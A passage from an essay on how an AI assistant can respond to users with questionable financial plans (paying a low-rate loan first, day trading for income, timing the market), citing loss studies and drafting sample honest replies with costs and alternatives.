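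The case for small wins is weak for Ana. Her debts are the same size, so she has no small one to start with, and she would close the loan only two months sooner than she could have closed the card. If the prospect of closing the loan led her to pay 13% more from the first month ($565 instead of $500), she would finish two months sooner than if she paid the card first at $500, but she would pay about $590 more in interest. If she paid more only after closing the loan, she would not save money, because by month 13 she would already have paid $1,476 in interest, more than the total interest under the card-first plan.

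The snowball makes much more sense if the loan is small. If Ana owed $500 on it instead of $5,000, with everything else the same, paying it first would cost only about $17 more, and she would close it in month 2 instead of month 6. Many people would happily pay $17 for that, so an assistant would have little reason to object.

She may also be able to get a sense of progress without paying extra interest. *"Repayment-by-Purchase" Increases Consumer Debt Repayment* (Donnelly, Lamberton and colleagues, 2024) studied a payment screen that lets people pay off particular purchases, such as a coffee, instead of part of a balance. Customers who chose to use it paid 12.18% more, though people who opt in may be keener to repay anyway. An assistant could show Ana when her card balance will fall below each round figure. If she pays the card first, it drops below $4,000 in month 4, $3,000 in month 7,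 $2,000 in month 10 and $1,000 in month 12.

It isn't yet clear how well such milestones work. J-PAL's *The Impact of Reframing Large Debt Burdens into Smaller Goals* describes a trial that randomly assigns 4,200 clients of a debt management provider to receive messages about smaller goals, messages of general encouragement, or neither, but gives no results. It does report that only about a third of the provider's clients complete their repayment plans, so Ana would have good reason to worry about giving up.

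### Good reasons to pay the loan first

Ana could know all of this and still sensibly want to clear the loan first. Her reason might be a belief the assistant can check, something she wants, or both.

| Her reason | What the assistant can check | What Ana decides |
|---|---|---|
| The loan's low rate is about to end | The date and the new rate | Nothing further, if she only wants to save money |
| She wants smaller monthly bills | When each plan lowers them, and by how much | What the relief is worth to her |
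| Her car is security for the loan | The loan terms and how steady her income is | What she would pay to protect the car |
| She owes the money to family | Whether they mind waiting, if she asks them | How much it matters to repay them first |
| She is afraid of giving up | What she would owe if she did | How much she values an early success |

**The low rate is ending.** Arithmetic can show whether this is a good reason to pay the loan first. If the loan's rate jumped from 6% to 30% after three months, paying the loan first throughout would be about $74 cheaper than starting with the card and switching to the loan when the rate rose. If the jump came after a year, starting with the card would still be about $255 cheaper, so paying the loan first could be a mistake even if Ana is right that the rate will rise.

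Paying off the loan first lowers her required payments from $200 to $100 in month 13, while paying off the card first does so in month 15. She may not realize that she would be paying $880 to have the smaller bill two months earlier. Paying down a card also usually lets her borrow on it again in an emergency, which paying down a loan doesn't.

The lender has no reason to take Ana's car while she keeps up the minimum payments, but she could lose it if she loses her income and can't pay. Her car is safe from month 13 if she pays the car loan first, and from month 23 if she pays the card first, so the extra interest buys ten months of protection. Her attitude to risk therefore matters after all, because the two plans differ in more than money. The assistant can help her estimate how likely she is to lose her job, but she decides how much to pay for protection.

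Ana may want to pay the low-interest debt first because she owes the money to her sister or, as in the earlier example, wants her brother's name off the loan. Once she knows that this order costs her $880, the assistant has nothing to correct.

Only Ana can say how much an early success would mean to her, but she may be wrong about which plan is safer if she loses motivation. Suppose she pays only the minimums after month 13. If she had been paying the card first, she would be out of debt in another 45 months. If she had been paying the loan first, she would owe $4,976 on the card, and clearing it would take 270 months because nearly all of each $100 payment would go on interest. Paying the loan first is safer only if closing it makes her much less likely to give up.

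### A reply to Ana

The assistant doesn't need to know which of these reasons applies before it answers. It can give her the price and the schedule together and let her decide whether her reason is worth the money. Sending only a card-first schedule would assume she has no good reason.

The stated cost should cover the whole plan and be in dollars. In another experiment, Amar and colleagues showed some players the total interest each debt had built up so far. Those players finished with about $2,800 less debt than players who saw only balances and rates, though the difference was of borderline statistical significance. Showing the interest each debt could add in the next round made almost no difference, perhaps because the amounts were smaller. Ana could easily dismiss the $4.50 her plan costs her in the second month, but the $880 it costs her overall is harder to ignore.

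The reply could read:

> Paying the loan first will cost you about $880 more in interest than paying the card first ($2,105 instead of $1,224), and you'll finish two months later. You may have a good reason to do it anyway, so here is the schedule you asked for:
>
> - Months 1–12: $400 to the loan and $100 to the card.
> - Month 13: $376 to the loan, which closes it, and $124 to the card.
> - Months 14–24: $500 to the card.
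> - Month 25: $105 to the card, which clears it.
>
> If you'd rather save the $880, you could pay $400 to the card and $100 to the loan until the card is clear in month 15, then put everything towards the loan. You'd finish in month 23. Both schedules assume the rates don't change and you put nothing new on the card. If the loan's rate is due to go up, I can redo the figures once you tell me when.

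## Day trading for an income

An assistant can calculate the cost of Ana's plan to the dollar because her lenders set their interest rates in advance. It can't predict Ben's income that precisely, because it would depend on share prices and how well he trades. But it can work out how much he would need to make and check how many people who tried something similar made that much.

### What it takes to make $3,000 a month

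To cover his spending of $3,000 a month, Ben has to make 10% a month on his $30,000, before tax. With 21 trading days in a month, that is about $143 a day, or 0.48% of his savings. Because he also lives on the money he trades with, if he only breaks even in the first month, he starts the second with $27,000 and needs to make 11.1%.

Every trade costs Ben money. A share has two prices, a lower one at which he can sell and a higher one at which he can buy, and the gap between them is called the spread. If the prices are $50.00 and $50.02, he loses about $12 by buying $30,000 worth and selling it straight away. Five such round trips a day cost $60, or $15,000 over a year of 250 trading days, even if his broker charges no commission. He would have to make about $203 a day to keep $143.

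Many day traders use leverage, which means trading with borrowed money. It makes gains and losses bigger but doesn't make a trader better at picking shares. US rules limit how much they can borrow. If Ben's broker lent him $3 for each $1 of his own, he could hold $120,000 of shares and would need a daily gain of only 0.12% to make his $143. But a 1% fall would cost him $1,200 instead of $300, and his spread costs would quadruple to $60,000 a year.

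Over many years, shareholders can all profit because companies earn money, but companies earn very little of it in a single day, so most of what Ben makes has to come from other traders. Many of those are professional firms with faster computers and better information. If he often buys from people who know more than he does, the price will often fall afterwards.

### How many people lose

The largest recent set of results comes from India, where the securities regulator, SEBI, published two studies in August 2026. They cover derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, such as a share index. A future commits both sides to trade later at a price they fix now. An option gives its buyer the right to buy or sell at a set price, in return for a fee called the premium. As Open Magazine's *SEBI F&O Loss Study Explained* points out, an option buyer can correctly guess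 the market's direction and still lose money if the move is too small or comes too late.

*Profitability of Individual Traders in the Equity Derivatives Segment (FY25–FY26)* (Patankar and Rath, 2026) covers 7.86 million clients of 15 large brokers, about 90% of the individuals who traded. After costs, 87.7% of them lost money in the year to March 2026, down from 90.9% the year before. The number of traders also fell by about a fifth, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that people traded better. The average result was a loss of about ₹117,000. Losers lost ₹147,000 on average, while winners made ₹122,000. Among traders with a declared income below ₹500,000 a year, the average loss was about ₹103,000, more than a fifth of a year's income for anyone in that group.

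Before costs, 82.1% of traders lost money. Brokerage, taxes and fees turned a profit into a loss for another 440,000 people, almost a third of those who had been ahead. Costs made up about 27% of the total net loss, and individuals lost the rest to other traders. Across the whole market, individuals lost about ₹720 billion before costs, while firms trading with their own money made ₹440 billion and foreign investors made ₹140 billion. Firms that used trading algorithms earned 99% of those two groups' profits.

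These figures include people who held their positions overnight or longer, so they don't cover only day trading. Still, three-quarters of the trading in index options took place within a day of the contract's expiry, which suggests that most of the money went into very short-term bets.

Chague, De-Losso and Giovannetti (2020), in *Day trading for a living?*, followed everyone who started day trading Brazilian index futures between 2013 and 2015. LeCompte's *Day Trading a Bust?* summarizes the June 2020 version of the paper. Of 19,646 beginners, 1,551 kept going for more than 300 trading sessions. Among those, 97% lost money after fees, 1.1% made more than the Brazilian minimum wage, and about eight people, or 0.5% (0.4% in an earlier version), made more than a bank teller. The researchers didn't count income tax or the cost of courses and trading software, so the traders' actual results were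 somewhat worse.

The 97% figure leaves out the 18,095 people who stopped trading sooner. Many probably quit because they were losing money, though some may have quit with a profit. LeCompte also cautions that those years may have been an unusually hard time to trade Brazilian index futures.

Even the most successful of the Brazilian traders had an income far less steady than a salary, averaging $310 a day with a standard deviation of $2,560. If daily results were independent and followed a bell curve, someone with that record would lose money in about three months out of ten, and Ben would still have to pay his rent in those months.

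### From derivatives to shares

The Indian figures probably overstate Ben's chance of losing money, because he wants to trade shares. An option buyer can predict a price move correctly and still lose money if the option expires before the move happens. Shares don't expire, so Ben wouldn't have that problem. Futures are a closer comparison because their prices move roughly in step with the underlying shares or index. In India, about 66% of people who traded futures lost money on them in the year to March 2026, compared with 87.7% for options.

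Patankar and Rath also summarize older studies from other countries. Jordan and Diltz (2003) found that about 67% of the US day traders they studied lost money and only about 20% made more than a marginal profit. In South Korea, about 75% of individuals who day traded index futures lost money. A clear majority lost in each study, but the percentages can't be compared closely because the studies cover different years, products and lengths of time.

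A better chance of breaking even wouldn't help Ben much, because he needs an income. About 3% of the persistent Brazilian traders made a profit, and only one in six of those earned more than a bank teller. Even if 20% of people who day trade shares made a worthwhile profit, Ben would still have to be among the few whose profit covers a household's spending, starting with only $30,000.

### What Ben may have wrong

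Ben could be mistaken about the odds for day traders in general, about his own odds, or about how much practice will help him. The assistant needs to find out which, because correcting each mistake takes different evidence.

If he thinks that most people who take day trading seriously make a living from it, the results above are enough to correct him. This is the simplest case, and the one that a standard risk warning deals with.

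He may know that most people lose and think that he is different. He could be right, since some people do seem to have a lasting advantage. Outlook Money's *The Longer You Trade F&O, The More Likely You Are To Lose* describes SEBI's second study, in which traders who had made more than ₹1 million in the three years to March 2024 had a 48% chance of making a profit over the next two years, compared with 9% for traders in general. Among people who traded in all five years to March 2026, 0.5%, or one in 200, made money every year. If each year's result had been independent of the others, and everyone had faced that year's overall odds, only about one in 120,000 would have done so.

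It isn't clear what these people have in common. Some may be skilled, and others may have more capital or use a different method. According to TaxGuru's *SEBI Studies Retail Equity Derivatives Trading Trends FY25-FY26* (2026), which reprints SEBI's press release, people who mainly sold options were the only group with a positive median return. But TradingQnA's *Win Rate, Capital, Experience* notes that the findings about strategy come from a sample of 5,050 traders, very few of whom were sellers. Selling options can also cause very large losses, so it would be a poor tip to pass on to Ben.

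Other facts about Ben change his odds only a little. In India, older traders and those with larger share portfolios lost less often, but 81% of traders over 60 still lost money, as did 58% of those with portfolios above ₹100 million. Patankar and Rath also divided traders by income, sex and state, and found no group in which most people made a profit.

Ben's own trading record would be the best evidence about him, but it would have to be long. The top Brazilian trader's daily results varied so much that it would take about 270 trading days for the average to be two standard errors above zero, a common threshold for ruling out luck. Two good months would be almost no evidence that Ben can trade profitably, especially if the market was rising. Between April 2024 and March 2026, Indian futures traders as a group made money in three of the four quarters when the market rose and lost money in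 all four when it fell.

If Ben expects to lose at first and improve with practice, the evidence is against him here as well. Chague and colleagues found no sign that the Brazilian day traders learned from experience, and a study of 3,470 day traders in Taiwan's futures market reached a similar conclusion. In India, 87.8% of new traders and 87.7% of returning traders lost money in the latest year. Outlook Money reports that in SEBI's second study, 91% of first-year traders lost money, compared with over 95% of those who had traded for four or more years in a row. The second comparison may differ from the first because it adds up several years of results, but neither suggests that practice helps.

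About 90% of Indian traders who had lost money two years in a row and kept trading lost again in the third year, only slightly more than the share of all traders who lost. The yearly figures were 91.6%, 92.0% and 90.0% for those with two losing years behind them, and 91.1%, 90.9% and 87.7% for all traders in the same years. An assistant therefore shouldn't tell someone who has lost twice that this proves they have no talent. It can tell them that their odds are about as bad as everyone else's and that another year of practice probably won't improve those odds.

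### When Ben isn't making a mistake

Some people trade because they enjoy it. Suppose Ben kept his job and traded with $3,000 in the evenings of his week off, expecting to lose some of it. At the spread in the earlier example, two round trips a day would cost him about $600 over a full trading year, plus whatever he lost to better traders. He could compare that with the cost of other hobbies. If he knows roughly what he is paying, the assistant has no false belief to correct.

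Others want a small chance of a large gain and accept that they will probably lose. Someone with the bold risk function from earlier, r(p) = √p, gives a 2% chance a weight of about 14%, so they value a 2% chance of $200,000 at about $28,000, although it pays only $4,000 on average. If Ben thinks like this, staking $15,000 on such a chance makes sense for him.

But he still needs to know the odds. In the two years to March 2026, about one Indian derivatives trader in 470 made more than ₹1 million, while one in 28 lost more than that. A large loss was about 17 times as likely as a large gain, which may put off even someone who wants a long shot and would accept odds of one in 470.

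Neither motive fits Ben's request very well. He asked for a plan to match his salary, and people don't usually expect a hobby or a lottery ticket to pay the rent. The assistant can ask what attracts him to trading, but it shouldn't assume that he secretly wants entertainment just because his plan is unlikely to work.

### Keeping the risk and improving the odds

A balanced fund, such as the earlier mix of 60% shares and 40% bonds, would give Ben much better odds of making money, but like the index fund, it would take away most of the risk he chose. After a year, his $30,000 would have either grown by $5,880, which is less than he spends in two months, or shrunk by $1,320, although he said he was willing to risk $15,000.

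A matched-risk alternative would keep the risk at about the level Ben chose and give him a better chance of getting what he wants. A simple betting model shows how this can work. Suppose he is willing to lose $15,000 for a chance to double it, and that he can make even-money bets that he wins 49% of the time. He keeps betting the same amount until he has either $30,000 or nothing. If his $15,000 covers N bets, and he wins each with probability p and loses with probability q = 1 − p, his chance of doubling his money is:

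P = 1 / (1 + (q/p)ᴺ)

| Size of each bet | Bets his $15,000 covers | Chance of doubling it |
|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | 1 | 49% |
| $1,500 | 10 | 40% |
| $150 | 100 | 1.8% |

All three plans end with either $30,000 or nothing, so the single bet, which has the best chance of reaching $30,000, is better than the other two whatever Ben's attitude to risk. Ben would make about 4,800 bets of $150 on average, or 19 each trading day for a year, and the small disadvantage in each one would add up until he had almost no chance of reaching $30,000. Day trading has the same weakness, because he would pay the spread on every trade.

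If Ben won 51% of his bets instead, the $150 bets would double his money 98% of the time, making them the best of the three plans. Frequent trading is a good plan for someone with a small advantage but a terrible one for someone with a small disadvantage, so a lot depends on whether Ben is right about his odds. If he is wrong, his willingness to take risks doesn't make the plan a good one.

The model implies that if Ben wants a risky investment, he would do better to hold it for a long time than to buy and sell it every day, not that he should put $15,000 on one trade. For example, he could buy shares in a few companies with the $15,000 and keep them for years. He would pay the spread only once each way and share in whatever the companies earned. He could still lose a lot, and it might be years before he had enough to leave his job.

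If he cares most about leaving, the plan closest to his goal may be to spend the same $15,000 on five months of living costs while he looks for freelance work or tries to start a business. He would risk about as much of his savings as he had already accepted losing, as long as he stopped when the money ran out. Whether his chances would be better depends on his skills and on who might hire him, so the assistant would have to ask about both before it could honestly call this a better plan.

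Ben could also cap his stake at an amount he can afford to lose. A cap of $3,000 would leave most of his savings untouched while he found out whether he was any good at trading. It wouldn't provide an income, because even a 10% monthly return would be only $300. It is also much less risk than Ben said he would take, so the assistant should offer it as an option and say that it is the more cautious one.

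A cap only works if Ben sticks to it and doesn't trade with borrowed money, which can make him lose more than he put in. Sticking to it may be hard. Outlook Money reports that about 88% of Indian traders who lost more than ₹1 million over three years kept trading in the next two years. Among those who lost money and then quit, the median loss in the final quarter was 2.2 times the trader's average profit in earlier winning quarters. It would help to keep the $3,000 in a separate account and decide beforehand not to add to it.

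### Do loss warnings work?

Regulators already make brokers warn people about these odds. In Britain, firms that sell contracts for difference (leveraged bets on a price) must disclose what share of their customers lose money. Bank of America's *Risk Disclosures on Derivatives* for clients in India states that "9 out of 10 individual traders" made net losses, a figure from a January 2023 SEBI study.

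Trading records don't show clearly whether such warnings change what people do. After SEBI published that study, the number of individual traders in its broker sample rose from 5.8 million in the year to March 2023 to 9.8 million two years later. It might have risen faster if people hadn't heard the odds. The number later fell to 7.9 million, but by then SEBI had tightened its trading rules and the government had raised the tax on derivatives. To measure the effect of a warning, researchers would have to compare similar traders who did and didn't receive it.

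Losing money often fails to stop people from trading, though it ought to be a stronger warning than reading about losses. SEBI's 2024 study found that more than 75% of loss-making traders kept trading despite losing money in consecutive years, according to TaxGuru (2024). The latest data also shows little sign that people who stop are learning from their losses. Between 86% and 89% of them had lost money in their last quarter, but about 85% of all quarterly results were losses, so they had hardly done worse than those who continued.

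A general warning may also fail to address the belief that keeps someone trading. Ben can accept that nine in ten people lose money and still expect to be the one who doesn't. An assistant, unlike a printed notice, can ask him why he expects to do better and how long his trading record is. But it shouldn't judge the correction by whether he gives up the plan.

### A reply to Ben

Ben asked for a plan that would match his salary, and the assistant has no honest way to write one that is likely to work. It can say so, give him the figures that matter most, and then suggest plans that still involve some risk. The reply could read:

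> I can't give you a day-trading plan that's likely to replace your salary. To cover $3,000 a month from $30,000, you'd need to make about 10% every month. In a Brazilian study of people who day traded index futures for more than 300 sessions, 97% lost money and about 1 in 200 earned more than a bank teller. The odds may be better with shares, but in an older US study about two in three day traders still lost money. Practice didn't seem to help much. You said you'd risk half your savings to get out of the office, and there are other ways to use some or all of that $15,000. It would cover five months of living costs while you freelance or start something of your own. How good a bet this is depends on what you can do, so it would help to know your experience. You could also buy a few companies' shares and hold them for years. You could lose a lot, and it probably won't get you out of your job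 soon, but you wouldn't pay trading costs every day. The most cautious of the three options is to keep your job and test your trading with $3,000 in a separate account, with no borrowing and no top-ups. I'd suggest recording every result after costs for at least a year, because a few good months could easily be luck. Does trading itself appeal to you, or do you mainly want to leave your job? And do you have a trading record that makes you expect better odds? If you still want to trade full time, I can help you plan it, starting with how much you're prepared to lose before you look for another job. Without a salary, your savings would last ten months if you only broke even.

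## Selling and buying back to time the market

Cara wants to sell her shares and buy them back at a lower price. Unlike Ben, who needs a large profit every month, she only needs to do better than if she kept her shares. If she sells at $100 a share and buys back at $80, she gets a quarter more shares for the same money. If the price rises to $120 instead, she can buy back five-sixths as many shares or keep waiting in cash. Waiting tends to cost money, because shares have usually earned more than cash over long periods.

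There is good evidence against this plan, but some common arguments against it are poor. Researchers also disagree about whether a small amount of timing can help.

### How often Cara would have to be right

In 1975, the economist William Sharpe concluded that a forecaster would have to be right about the next year at least seven times out of ten to profit from switching between US shares and cash, according to *The Odds of Profitable Market Timing* (2021), which updates his article.

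A simple model gives a similar answer. Suppose shares return 7% in an average year with a volatility of 16%, cash pays a certain 3%, and share returns follow a bell curve. Shares then beat cash in about 60% of years. Spread over all years, their gains over cash average 8.6 percentage points a year and their shortfalls average 4.6. If Cara makes the right call in a proportion *a* of both the good and the bad years, her average return above cash is:

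a × 8.6 − (1 − a) × 4.6

Someone who always holds shares earns 4 points more than cash, and Cara matches this when *a* is about 0.65. If she decided by tossing a coin each year, she would earn only 2 points more than cash.

But someone who wants less risk doesn't need to be right 65% of the time. At that accuracy, Cara would be in shares only about half the time, and her volatility would be about 12% instead of 16%. She would have to be right only about 57% of the time to match a steady mix of shares and cash with the same volatility as her own plan. These figures leave out tax and trading costs. *Challenges of Incorporating Tactical Views* (2014), from the investment firm AQR, estimates that someone shifting money between two unrelated investments must be right in about 60% of years to break even.

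Cara would struggle to find out whether she is that good. If she made one call a year, she would need about 45 years of results to distinguish 65% accuracy from chance using a two-standard-error test, and about 200 years to distinguish 57%.

The difficulty of timing the market also depends on the period. In *Market Timing and Roulette Wheels*, Bauer and Dahlquist (2001) compared buying and holding with every possible pattern of switching in and out. Between 1995 and 1999, holding the shares of large US companies beat about 99.8% of more than a million patterns, because the market rose strongly and almost any time in cash was costly. The difficulty varied a lot between 1926 and 1999.

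### What fund investors lose through their timing

An assistant might tell Cara that investors lose more than 1% a year through bad timing. This figure usually comes from the research firm Morningstar, which publishes an annual study of US funds. The latest edition, *Mind the Gap 2026* (Ptak, 2026), estimates that the average dollar in nearly 23,000 funds earned 8.7% a year over the ten years to December 2025, while the funds returned 9.9%, a gap of about 1.2 percentage points a year.

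The gap was only 0.4 points for US stock funds, and about zero for funds that hold a broad range of large US companies. If Cara owns a fund like that, the headline figure is a poor guide to how people in her position did. Gaps were wider in more volatile funds. From January 2024 to June 2026, a group of bitcoin funds gained 8.5% a year, but the average dollar in them lost 5.8% a year, because investors put in much of the money after prices had risen.

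A fund's total return is what someone would earn by investing once and leaving the money alone. The average dollar's return, or dollar-weighted return, is the constant rate that would produce the final balance, given the starting balance and all later deposits and withdrawals. It gives more weight to periods when investors had more money in the fund.

The timing of deposits can make a saver's dollar-weighted return lower than her fund's return even when she has made no mistake. Suppose she puts $10,000 into a fund that gains 20% in its first year. She then adds another $10,000, and the fund gains 5%, its normal return, in the second year. The fund's total return is 12.2% a year. Her dollar-weighted return is 10%, because $10,000 growing for two years at 10% and another $10,000 growing for one year come to $23,100, which is what she has. The gap is 2.2 points, even though her second deposit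 earned what she could have expected and she couldn't go back and invest it before the good year.

Researchers call this the hindsight effect. In *Bad Timing Does Not Cost Investors 15% of Their Funds' Returns*, Fulkerson, Jordan and colleagues (2026) separated it from the effect of poor timing in the sample behind Morningstar's 2025 study. Morningstar had also reported a gap of 1.2 points, but Fulkerson and colleagues found that poor timing cost investors only 0.10% a year. On $100,000, that is $100 a year instead of $1,200.

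Riley (2026) explains in *Do Investors Really Lose 15% of Fund Returns to Bad Timing?* that if fund returns were random, people who chased past winners would show a large gap without becoming any poorer. But his team also found no sign that investors gain from timing. The result covers investors as a whole, so some individuals may lose a lot.

The dispute is older than Morningstar's recent reports. *Measuring Investors Historical Returns* (2012) examines Dichev's estimate that poor timing cost investors in NASDAQ shares 5.3% a year between 1973 and 2002. Muñoz and Vicente likewise argue that earlier research on fund investors ignored the hindsight effect and made those investors' timing look worse than it was.

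Ptak accepts part of the criticism. He warns against treating the gap as proof that individual investors are foolish, since investing part of every paycheck or regularly rebalancing a portfolio can also create one. His figures suggest another cause besides bad timing. Over the decade, investors took about $1.6 trillion out of US stock funds and put about $1.5 trillion into taxable bond funds, which returned far less. Some of them were probably nearing retirement and wanted less risk. Counting the return they gave up as a timing loss would treat their risk preference as a mistake.

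DALBAR (2026), another research firm, reports a much larger gap of 4.89 points for bond fund investors in 2025. But it compares their returns with those of a bond index, so the gap can also reflect fees and differences between their funds and the index.

None of these studies tests Cara's plan. They add up all investors' deposits and withdrawals, most of which have nothing to do with selling all one's shares and waiting for a crash. An assistant that corrected Cara by quoting 1.2% as the cost of her plan would be misstating what the figure measures.

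Another popular argument against timing is that missing a few of the market's best days ruins an investor's returns. In AQR's *(So) What If You Miss the Market’s N Best Days?* (2025), Clifford Asness objects that this assumes a timer picks exactly the wrong days, which is about as unlikely as picking exactly the right ones. US shares returned 9.3% a year from January 1997 to April 2024. Someone who missed the 30 best days would have earned 2.4% a year, but someone who missed the 30 worst would have earned 17.4%. Asness still thinks almost everyone should avoid timing, because most people are bad at it and doing it without skill is harmful. He asks advisers to say so instead of using a bad argument, even for a good purpose.

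### The case for timing a little

Cara could be right that the market is expensive. A common measure of this is the Shiller P/E ratio, which divides share prices by companies' average earnings over the past ten years, after inflation. AQR's 2014 study found that when this ratio was high, US shares tended to return less over the next five years. The pattern was weaker over one year or three months, and when the researchers judged the ratio at each point using only the data available at the time.

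They then tested a strategy that varied its shareholding between 50% and 150% of its money, borrowing when necessary and holding less when shares looked expensive. From 1957 to 2014, it earned 4.6% a year above cash with a volatility of 14.0%. Simply holding shares earned 5.2% above cash with a volatility of 15.3%. Mixing those shares with enough cash to match the strategy's volatility would have earned about 4.8%, slightly more than the strategy.

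Shares can stay expensive for a long time. During the 1990s boom, the strategy's strongest sell signal came at the end of 1991, more than eight years before the market peaked. Someone who acted on it would have missed most of the boom, even though they were right that shares were expensive by past standards.

*Market Timing* (Asness, Ilmanen and Maloney, 2017) describes the results of timing by valuation as "directionally right but weak and disappointing" outside the data used to devise it. The paper proposes adding momentum, the tendency of markets that have recently risen or fallen to keep moving the same way for some months. In the 2014 tests, combining valuation and momentum did modestly better than holding shares throughout, before trading costs. If shares are expensive but still rising, valuation favours selling and momentum favours holding, so the combined strategy gives little support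 for selling everything.

*A Case Study for Using Value and Momentum at the Asset Class* (Haghani and Dewey, 2016) reports a larger gain, finding that moving money between types of investment by simple measures of valuation and momentum would have added about 2.66% a year between 1975 and 2013. The test used past data, and people who design such tests already know which rules have worked. Haghani founded an investment firm and AQR uses some market timing, so neither is neutral. Their evidence still counts against telling Cara that all timing is useless.

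Changing the proportion of shares can also make sense for someone whose attitude to risk stays the same. In a standard formula from the economist Robert Merton, the share of an investor's money to put in stocks is:

(expected return on shares − return on cash) / (risk aversion × variance of shares)

Suppose Cara is comfortable with 75% in shares when she expects them to beat cash by 4 points a year. If she comes to expect only 2 points, and nothing else changes, the formula halves her holding to 37.5%. Under the formula, she would sell everything only if she expected shares to do no better than cash. The assistant can ask her whether she expects this or only expects lower returns than usual.

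The evidence therefore counts against Cara's belief if she means that her feeling that prices are too high can tell her when to sell everything and when to buy it back. Even a fixed rule based on a century of prices had limited success at this, and she has given no reason to think her feeling is more reliable. The evidence does support the weaker belief that high prices tend to lead to lower returns over the following years. It is still unclear whether small, rule-based changes would leave her better off after costs.

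### Three quarters of the time or three quarters of the money

Suppose Cara has no skill at timing, and her plan keeps her in shares three quarters of the time. Her choices are unrelated to what the market does next, so they work like random ones. With the same returns as before, she can expect:

0.75 × 7% + 0.25 × 3% = 6% a year

Her volatility has two sources. Shares vary around their own average while she holds them, and she also moves between an investment that averages 7% and one that pays 3%. The variance, or the square of the volatility, is:

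0.75 × 16² + 0.75 × 0.25 × (7 − 3)² = 192 + 3 = 195

The square root is about 14, so her volatility is about 14%. This assumes she chooses once a year, but choosing monthly would make almost no difference.

Now suppose she always keeps 75% of her money in shares and 25% in cash, rebalancing occasionally to maintain that split. Her expected return is still 6%, but her volatility is 0.75 × 16% = 12%. She is always partly protected, whereas her own plan protects her completely for a quarter of the time and leaves her fully exposed the rest.

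| Shares that year | Steady mix | Cara's plan if she is in shares (3 in 4) | Cara's plan if she is in cash (1 in 4) | Average for Cara's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain 23% | +18% | +23% | +3% | +18% |
| Lose 25% | −18% | −25% | +3% | −18% |

Whatever shares do, her plan gives the same average result as the mix, but its results are more spread out because they also depend on whether she happens to be in or out of the market. Economists call such a plan a mean-preserving spread of the mix. The mix therefore has second-order stochastic dominance over her plan, which means that risk-averse people should prefer the mix. AQR likewise argues that switching between investments without skill does harm even when it doesn't lower the average return.

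| Plan | Expected return | Volatility | Chance of any loss in a year | Chance of losing more than 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All shares, all the time | 7% | 16% | 33% | 4.6% |
| All shares, three quarters of the time | 6% | 14% | 25% | 3.4% |
| Steady 75% shares, 25% cash | 6% | 12% | 31% | 1.5% |
| Steady 87% shares, 13% cash | 6.5% | 14% | 32% | 2.9% |

Her plan is less likely than the 75/25 mix to end the year with a loss, because cash never loses money in this model, but it is more than twice as likely to lose over 20%. If Cara wants to avoid a crash, the mix suits her better. Real markets fall sharply more often than a bell curve predicts, so all the chances in the last column are probably too low.

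The usual advice to stay fully invested raises her expected return from 6% to 7%, but it also raises her volatility from 14% to 16%. An assistant that gives this advice without mentioning the extra risk overrides her attitude to risk. The 75/25 mix keeps her expected return and lowers her risk. If she is comfortable with the risk in her own plan, the 87/13 mix matches it and has an expected return about half a percentage point higher.

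Moving to a mix means selling some shares, and Cara may owe tax on the sale. She would do most of this selling only once, whereas under her own plan she could owe tax every time she sold at a profit.

### Investing all at once or in instalments

If Cara has already sold, or inherits some money, she can buy shares all at once or in regular instalments (dollar-cost averaging). Instalments can stop her from buying at a high price, but the price may also rise before she has invested all the money.

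Suppose she has $12,000 and compares putting it all into shares now with investing $1,000 at the start of each month for a year. If she invests monthly, an average of 54% of her money is in shares over the year. The table ignores compounding.

| Plan for the first year | Expected gain | Volatility |
|---|---|---|
| All in shares now | $840 | 16% |
| Twelve monthly instalments | $620 | 9.8% |
| Steady 54% shares, 46% cash | $620 | 8.7% |
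| All in cash | $360 | 0% |

Instalments cost her about $220 in expected gains but lower her risk. In this model, the lump sum finishes ahead of the instalments about 58% of the time. As with random timing, a steady mix gives the same expected gain as the instalments with less risk, because it spreads her exposure evenly over the year, while the instalments put little at risk in January and nearly everything in December.

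Under either plan, all her money is in shares by the end of the year. If that is more risk than she wants, investing in instalments only delays it, and she would do better to choose a mix with less in shares and keep it. Investing part of each salary is different because she doesn't have that money any earlier.

She may still prefer instalments because she fears regret. If shares fell 20% in the first month, she would lose $2,400 if she had invested everything at once, but only $200 if she had invested one instalment. She might blame herself for the larger loss, or sell in a panic and stay out. If she knows that instalments cost about $220 on average and is willing to pay that to limit an early loss, she isn't making a mistake. If she would otherwise keep all her money in cash out of fear, instalments also give her a higher expected gain.

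The assistant should correct Cara only if she thinks instalments will earn more on average. Morningstar's *Mind the Gap 2023* (2023) found that instalments can help with discipline, but found no evidence that they would have significantly improved dollar-weighted returns. Ptak recommends a regular schedule to people who might otherwise trade on recent news. For someone like Cara, who wants to act on a feeling about the market, the discipline may be worth more than the model suggests.

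### A reply to Cara

Cara asked for dates, and the assistant can't honestly supply them. It can tell her which parts of the evidence are strong and offer her a way to reduce her risk without having to guess when a crash will come. The reply could read:

> I don't know of a reliable way to tell when to sell and when to buy back. You could be right that shares are expensive, and high prices have tended to mean lower returns over the next five years or so, but they're a poor guide to the next few months, and shares can stay expensive for years. I'm fairly confident that selling everything on a feeling is a poor way to end up with more money. I'm much less sure about small changes, such as holding fewer shares when they're expensive and already falling. Some research supports that, but much of it comes from firms that use these strategies. If you're worried about a crash, you could keep about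 75% in shares and 25% in cash all the time. Assuming shares average 7% a year and cash pays 3%, you'd expect about 6%, the same as if you were fully in shares for a random three quarters of the time, but with smaller swings. If shares fell 25% in a year, you'd lose about 18%. Staying fully invested has a higher expected return, 7%, but you'd take the whole 25% loss. Are you mainly afraid of a fall, or do you expect shares to do worse than cash? And will you need any of this money in the next few years? I'd check the tax before selling anything. If you still want to time the market, I can help you write down now how much you'll sell, when you'll buy back, and what you'll do if prices rise instead.

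## What suitability rules require when a client is mistaken

Human advisers also have clients like Ben and Cara, and suitability rules legally require them to recommend only what fits the client's goals, finances and risk preference. The rules apply to the adviser's recommendation, not to the client's own plan. If Ben asks a broker to suggest a day-trading strategy, the broker may have to refuse, but the broker can usually carry out trades Ben places himself without comment. Whether these rules bind AI assistants is a separate matter, but they show how regulators have divided such decisions between adviser and client.

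### What American brokers and advisers owe Ben

FINRA, which regulates US brokers, sets out three duties in its rule *2111. Suitability*. One of them, the reasonable-basis duty, requires a broker to understand a strategy's risks and rewards and to have good reason to think it suits at least some investors. Day trading could meet this duty, since it may suit a few wealthy and experienced people.

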